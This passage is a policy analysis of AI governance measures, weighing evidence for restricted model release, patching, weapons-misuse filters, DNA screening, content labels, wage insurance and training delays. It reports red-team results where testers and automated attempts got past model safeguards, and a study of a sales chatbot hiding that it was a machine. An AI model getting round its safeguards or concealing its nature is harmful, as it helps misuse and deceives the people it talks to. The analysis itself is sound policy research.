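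Every year the Treasury also runs a "data call", in which it describes an attack in detail and insurers estimate their losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware around the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme spends only $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version could be cheap.

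Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors expect the exercise to be useful even if the estimates are rough, because writing a detailed scenario can reveal countermeasures. Rough estimates can also expose gaps in a policy. In 2006 American actuaries estimated that a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack on New York could cause $778 billion in insured losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Actuaries to White House* (2006). That is nearly eight times the programme's recent cap.

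The theory behind the proposal comes from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which divides disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Estimates based only on past losses miss the second and third groups. Writing scenarios moves disasters from the third group into the second, where underwriters can estimate their probability and cost. The paper recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which should make the underwriters less likely to give a scenario a high probability just because it is vivid.

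One objection is that an AI disaster could be global, with one failure setting off others, while the terrorism scenarios are narrow and local. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that an AI-enabled epidemic or cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already estimate. They add that in 2001 people also thought terrorism was uninsurable.

Another worry is that official disaster stories would spread panic and stifle innovation. Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriting to prevent this by giving less weight to implausible scenarios. This reply is weaker, because the terrorism exercise estimates what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. It would supply the loss for the break-even formula, but not the probability or the share of risk removed. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities too, but EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data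 for predicting large AI losses.

Insurers also lose no money if they misjudge an imaginary attack. Even the prices of real policies can mislead. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to complete checklists instead of becoming safer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, still thinks insurers could make frontier AI safer if the law required companies to buy cover designed for catastrophes.

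FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, objects that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk, since most cyber incidents are not terrorism, and wants a separate federal programme. This objection concerns paying cyber claims through the existing programme and does not rule out borrowing its data call. The most serious limit of the data call is that insured losses are only part of the harm. An estimate built from insurance claims would include damage to a flooded data centre but leave out the losses of uninsured families and a loss of trust in elections.

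### When is it worth waiting?

When a government weighs the two sides of the evidence dilemma, waiting has value only if new information could change its decision.

Suppose a rule costs an unrecoverable $1 billion to set up. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $3 billion of harm. Adopting it now gains $0.5 billion on average. Now suppose a one-year study would settle whether the danger is real. If $0.4 billion of the harm would occur during that year, waiting gains $0.8 billion on average, because the government never pays for a rule it doesn't need. If $1.5 billion would occur, waiting gains only $0.25 billion, so it is better to act now.

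Waiting has no benefit if nobody carries out the study or its results are unclear. A government that waits may also lose the chance to decide calmly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a political backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

Governments can also act now in ways that are easy to change, such as giving a rule an expiry date so that legislators have to reconsider it. The terrorism insurance programme began as a temporary measure, and Congress has renewed it several times. But companies may delay spending on compliance if they expect a rule to lapse, and a useful rule can expire because legislators are deadlocked over something else.

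Staged duties start small and increase if the danger grows. A regulator might first allow a release to a limited group of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider one. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more automatic system, based on bank regulation, for models that companies use internally. Each model gets a score equal to its training computation multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A higher score requires stronger isolation, more testing and more audits. An isolated model would otherwise score close to zero however capable it was, so Mehta adds a minimum value for reach and recalculates the score whenever the reach changes. Companies would know the rules in advance, and small developers would face few duties. But the factors are estimates, and companies would have an incentive to argue for low ones.

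The benefit of restricting access to a capability shrinks over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how falling costs give more and more actors reason to acquire a capability once someone has demonstrated it. An assessment should therefore treat such a restriction as a delay. In the starting case of the break-even table, removing 10% of the risk for two years is worth $400 million in total, and more if defenders use that time to fix their systems.

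### Learning after a rule takes effect

For rare catastrophes, the absence of disaster is very weak evidence that a rule works. If a rule cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1.8%, the chance of ten years without a disaster rises only from about 82% to 83%. Assessors therefore have to look at more frequent events, such as near misses, and check whether each step through which the rule is supposed to reduce risk works.

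Incident reports can supply some of this evidence. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal AI incident database, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, to collect missing data on the frequency and size of losses.

A reporting rule that works can increase the number of reports. Suppose companies have 100 serious incidents in a year and report 20% of them, or 20. After the rule takes effect, incidents fall to 80 but companies report 60% of them, or 48. Reports have more than doubled while incidents have fallen by a fifth. A government that had defined success as fewer reports would scrap a rule that worked, and would give companies a reason not to report incidents.

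A second source helps separate the two effects. If companies report 40 incidents and auditors independently find 30, including 20 of the same ones, the companies reported two-thirds of what the auditors found. If they also reported two-thirds of all incidents, the total is about 60. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if companies and auditors tend to find the same conspicuous incidents and miss the same hidden ones.

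Comparing jurisdictions can show what would have happened without a rule. If fraud losses fall from $100 million to $90 million in a country that adopts a rule and rise from $100 million to $120 million in a similar country without one, the estimated effect is a $30 million reduction, not $10 million. This method works badly for frontier models because the same few companies sell the same models almost everywhere. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after California's law, but a company that improved its testing for California has probably improved it for New Yorkers too.

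Audits show whether a company follows a rule, not whether the rule reduces harm. Auditors need access to internal records, and independent researchers need protection from lawsuits when they look for flaws. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests legal safe harbours for such researchers as a near-term improvement.

Exercises can test the response to an incident before a real one happens. A government could stage a break-in by an AI agent and measure how long the report takes to reach someone who can act on it. Such a test might have revealed the problem with the tip-off inbox in Australia before the Medicare breach. Mehta proposes testing his system with one team that simulates threats and another that responds to them. But participants know that an exercise is coming, so they may perform better than they would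 without warning.

### Matching the method to the harm

Fraud is common enough to study with a randomised experiment. A regulator could require randomly chosen banks to hold large payments to new recipients for a day, then compare their customers' losses with those at other banks. Nobody can run such an experiment on biological attacks, and a randomised trial of an election rule would be hard to defend if it left some voters less protected. The table suggests which methods suit each kind of harm.

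| Kind of harm | Before adoption | After adoption | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe, such as a biological attack | Capability tests, scenarios, break-even analysis over a wide range | Near misses, exercises, audits of safeguards | Treating quiet years as proof of success |
| Frequent crime, such as fraud | Small trials, ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Victim surveys, comparisons of similar places or firms | Treating more reports as more crime |
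| Diffuse political harm | Persuasion experiments, review of effects on rights | Audits of chatbot answers, repeated surveys of the same people | Demanding proof that votes changed |
| Slow economic change | Economic models run with several forecasts | Payroll and tax records over many years | Crediting or blaming the policy for changes in interest rates or trade |

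## How do actual measures fare under these tests?

Nobody has yet shown that a rule on frontier models reduced real-world harm. The measures with the best evidence, such as basic security standards for firms and wage insurance, are older and work outside the model. Most of that evidence comes from a time when AI mattered little, so it applies only partly today.

### Restricted release to defenders

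In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies on identity checks, and OpenAI says vetted defenders get a model that refuses fewer security requests. The company has been expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

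By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them.

Fixing flaws has gone much worse, at least in open-source software, the only software where outsiders can measure it. As of 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings. It had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had published fixes for 629 of the findings, or 12%. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. If the two counts are comparable, the share fixed has doubled, but the backlog of reported flaws has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

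Patrick Garrity, whose data on exploited flaws appeared earlier, counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of his figures, explains that 217 is the number Anthropic's ledger marks "fixed", while 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and those could be most of the benefit.

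Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time.

The restriction delayed open access to similar capabilities by less than five months. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published them around the end of August. In one test reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100%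 of simulated attacks. The general trend doesn't depend on their findings. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months between open-weight and frontier models in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each restricted release therefore tends to delay open access for less time than the one before.

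Maintainers bear much of the burden. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Defenders outside the scheme lack access, although Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic has since merged its programmes into three tiers and widened access.

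The scheme fails if someone else finds a flaw while it waits in the queue. Anthropic sees this happening more often. From January 2027 it will cut the time maintainers have to fix flaws before it publishes them from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)). The shorter deadlines make sense if maintainers can keep up, but otherwise publication will reveal unfixed flaws to attackers.

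Critics mainly question whether the hurry was justified. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. After little more than a month, that is weak evidence that the hurry was unnecessary, since victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. The head start was probably worth having, but defenders used it well mainly where paid staff maintain the code, as at Firefox, where fixes rose sixfold.

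### Faster patching and resilience tests

Patching protects a firm whichever model the attacker has. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that meet five basic requirements, including installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days. The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful firms are more likely to apply, so certification surely accounts for only part of that difference. Even a quarter of the effect would be well worth the few hundred pounds that certification costs the smallest firms, though fixing the problems it reveals can cost far more.

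Resilience tests are meant to find weaknesses that a checklist misses. Since January 2025, an EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required the most important financial firms to let hired experts attack their live systems at least every three years. These tests do find problems, but there is no public estimate of how many real attacks they prevent, and three years is a long gap when hacking ability doubles within months. AI could help here. In *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Yong (2026) points out that AI also speeds up the detection of intruders and the response to them.

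Few people dispute that patching helps, despite the risk of rushed updates and the problem of old equipment. The disagreement is over who should pay when the owner of a vulnerable machine, such as a small hospital or a volunteer project, cannot afford it.

### Safeguards against weapons misuse

Testing before release is meant to show whether a model could help build a weapon, so that the developer can add filters or withhold the model. The filters work fairly well. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick a Claude model into giving harmful answers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without filters and 4.4% of the time with filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

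Skilled people are better at getting past safeguards than automated attempts are. Testers at the AI Security Institute have found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but for biological misuse this took them about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That extra effort would deter a casual user more than a determined group. None of these figures measures how many attacks the filters prevented, and that number may be zero in any given year.

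In Anthropic's test, the filters raised computing costs by 24% and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Biologists are affected more when a company blocks nearly everything in their field, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Fable 5. The safeguards have no effect once a comparable open-weight model is available, and they are wasted if the tests were wrong about what the model can do. Supporters and critics disagree most about how much a chatbot helps people who lack laboratory skill, and the one large trial with novices was too small to settle the question.

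### Screening of DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, which usually comes from a company that makes it to order. Screening means the company compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. It works the same way whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

Two studies tested how well screening works. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt (2024) used simple tricks to disguise pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in *Science*, used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins with unfamiliar sequences that might preserve their function. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After being updated, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions judged most likely to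 work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful.

The second study is encouraging because defenders closed most of the gap within months and at low cost. Screening software is free, and most of the expense is staff time for checking suspicious orders. Legitimate customers also face some delay.

The weakest DNA supplier matters more than the average one, because even if 95 of 100 suppliers screen orders perfectly, a patient attacker can still buy from the other five. An attacker may also split an order between companies that don't share information, or use a benchtop machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. American rules from 2024 covered only buyers with federal research money. The main disagreement is over whether to make screening compulsory for everyone. Suppliers who already screen have reason to want this, since rivals who skip it can be cheaper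 and faster.

### Labels on AI content and automated accounts

AI labels on written arguments do not seem to make people discount them or think harder about them, as labels are meant to. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although more than nine in ten participants believed them.

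Warnings on video are not much more reliable. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026), many people who had been warned that a video confession was fake still relied on it when judging whether the person was guilty.

Labels have more effect on whether people believe a factual claim, but they also lower belief in true claims. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people trusted headlines less when a label said AI had written them, whether or not the headlines were true. Labelling a headline as false had an effect three times as large. Labelling only some items can also make the rest look more trustworthy, a problem researchers first noticed with fact-checkers' warnings.

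Telling people that they are talking to a machine may matter more. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot hid that it was a machine, it sold as much as skilled staff did. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. The result is only suggestive for politics, because voters weighing an argument may respond differently from customers on a sales call. Since 2019, California has banned bots from hiding that they are bots to influence a vote.

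Both measures are cheap, but a covert operator has no reason to comply with either. A campaign that honestly labels its cartoon may lose some trust, which a foreign operation with fake journalists avoids by not labeling its content. Defenders of labels reply that voters have a right to know who or what is addressing them, even if knowing doesn't change their minds. That is a good argument for labels, but it doesn't show that they protect voters from manipulation.

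### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, which gives people a reason to return to work soon. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) studied an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, which covered half the difference for up to two years. Only people aged 50 or over qualified, so the researchers could compare those just above and just below that age. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The programme probably paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

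In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, researchers offered a similar supplement to randomly chosen displaced workers and found little effect. The difference might come from the workers' ages or the state of the job market, so the American result may not hold everywhere.

Some retraining programmes work better than others. A randomised evaluation of the main American public scheme found that access to paid training had not clearly raised earnings after two and a half years. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of "sectoral" programmes, which choose applicants carefully and train them for particular jobs that local employers want to fill. Earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes are small, and a government that expanded them quickly would have to accept less suitable applicants and find many more willing employers.

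Wage insurance and training could fail to help workers displaced by AI for reasons that did not apply to trade. Wage insurance covers people who lose a job, but the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is that employers hire fewer beginners. Training takes a year or two, and by then software may do the new job too. These programmes are the obvious answer to people who expect AI to affect a few occupations, but those who expect it to replace most office work think they would only delay the problem.

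### Taxes and public shares in AI profits

If AI moves income from workers to owners, the state can take part of the owners' gain and pass it on to workers. The sums need not be large at first. In the earlier example, wages fell by 0.6 while capital income rose by 8.6, so a public claim on 7% of the extra capital income would have replaced the lost wages.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, a common worry about such dividends, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This finding may not hold for payments large enough to live on. Alaska's oil also can't move abroad, unlike an AI company's profits.

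Companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. A 15% global minimum tax was meant to limit this, but in January 2026 the countries behind it agreed to exempt American-based multinationals from its main rules, and most leading AI companies are American. Governments can avoid part of this problem by owning shares in AI companies. If a government buys shares at the market price, that price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the government gains only if the companies do better than that. If it demands shares in return for a favour, as the United States did when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it pays less for them but then profits when a company it is supposed to regulate does well.

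### Approval, incident reports and liability

Pre-release approval could stop a dangerous model in any domain that regulators can test for. It has no record with frontier AI, and the nearest comparison is medicine. The economist Peltzman (1973) estimated that a 1962 law tightening drug approval in the United States more than halved the number of new drugs without making them better on average. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Tests for AI are also less mature than drug trials. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that disputed judgement calls about blocking models will be unavoidable. He supports the power to block them anyway because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests.

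Approval for release also comes too late to prevent damage that models do inside the company, as in the summer's incidents. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead proposes a fixed wait before internal use. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for 10 days. The wait would rise over time to perhaps 90 days. A fixed number of days is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk, but it delays safe models as well as unsafe ones.

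Incident reporting is cheaper and better supported by evidence. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell customers about stolen data. The laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. A similar gain from AI incident reports would be modest but worth the paperwork. Reporting fails when companies don't notice their incidents or nobody reads the reports, and OpenAI's email to an Australian tip-off inbox nearly failed in both ways.

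Liability doesn't require a regulator to predict the harm, but it suits frequent, traceable losses, such as fraud through a badly secured product, better than catastrophes. It can also extend too far up the supply chain. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found that when lawsuits over medical implants began to threaten the chemical companies that supplied the plastics, those suppliers withdrew and innovation in implants fell sharply. A model developer is in a similar position to the plastics supplier, which is why the disagreement over liability is mostly about how far up the chain it should extend.

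### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives better alignment and better protection of the model's weights as the main reasons. It calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

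The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group assumes that research and development continue in the meantime, so the postponed run starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland, who wrote up the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model because they apply to every generation of AI. Under such a rule, a company must wait for some time after training a new AI system before using it for AI research. The table gives Lifland's medians, which are uncertain. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

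| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day one by 126 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check. All these figures depend on the model's assumption that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development.

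A pure deferral is worth little under the break-even formula. If dangerous capabilities bring an expected loss of $2 billion a year, as in the starting case, putting them off by two and a half days saves about $14 million. A leading company probably loses more than that by launching a model six weeks late. The delay can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to prevent a theft of its weights, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

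Anthropic has also adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) considers this wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement, while Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. They agree more about competitive pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing down together, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

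### Should governments act on models or on society?

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) use the term "societal adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from a given level of AI ability, rather than limit the ability or its spread. They divide these measures into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Britain's rule on payment fraud helps with defence and repair. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment, whether a person or an AI deceived the customer.

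Suppose a control on models removes 30% of a $2 billion yearly risk but lasts only six months before open-weight models catch up. It is worth $300 million. A resilience programme that removes 5% of the same risk but lasts ten years is worth $1 billion. However, the model control can start next week, while the programme may need three years to have any effect, and these totals don't account for that difference.

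Controls on models are more worthwhile than resilience when only a few developers' models have the dangerous ability, when turning the model's answer into harm takes little further work, and when the harm is permanent. Help with designing a new biological weapon meets all three conditions. Resilience is the better choice once the ability is widely available, or when the same defence also works against people without AI. This is already the case for fraud, fake images and attacks on unpatched machines. For the most capable hacking models a government needs both, because restricting release helps little unless someone uses the extra months to fix vulnerabilities.

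Resilience is easy to support in principle, but budgets rarely include it. The AI Security Institute has a resilience team that studies over-reliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and financial instability, and funds outside research (*Navigating the uncharted*). This research can show which defences work, but hospitals and volunteer programmers still need money to install them.

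| Measure | Evidence of effect | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Many flaws found, few known fixes in open-source code | Moderate; falls on maintainers and excluded defenders | Open-weight models catch up within months |
| Patching and resilience tests | Far fewer insurance claims, partly because careful firms sign up | Low to moderate | Old systems and owners without money |
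| Testing and safeguards for weapons | Filters block most attempts; no measure of attacks prevented | Moderate; hinders some biologists | Do not bind open-weight models |
| DNA screening | Good after software updates, poor in a test of real suppliers | Low | One careless supplier is enough |
| Labels and bot disclosure | No clear effect on written persuasion; large effect on sales calls | Low | Deceivers don't comply |
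| Wage insurance and retraining | Good results in some programmes, none in others | Low to high, depending on scale | Misses people who never get a first job |
| Taxes and public shares | Alaska's dividend did not reduce employment | Possibly less investment | Profits move abroad |
| Pre-release approval | None for AI | Possibly high, through delay | Immature tests |
| Incident reporting | About 6% less identity theft under a similar rule | Low | Incidents that nobody notices |
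| Liability | Changes suppliers' behaviour, not always for the better | Uncertain | Damage larger than the company |
| Six-week training delay | Two to three days' deferral in one model | High for the company | Research continues meanwhile |
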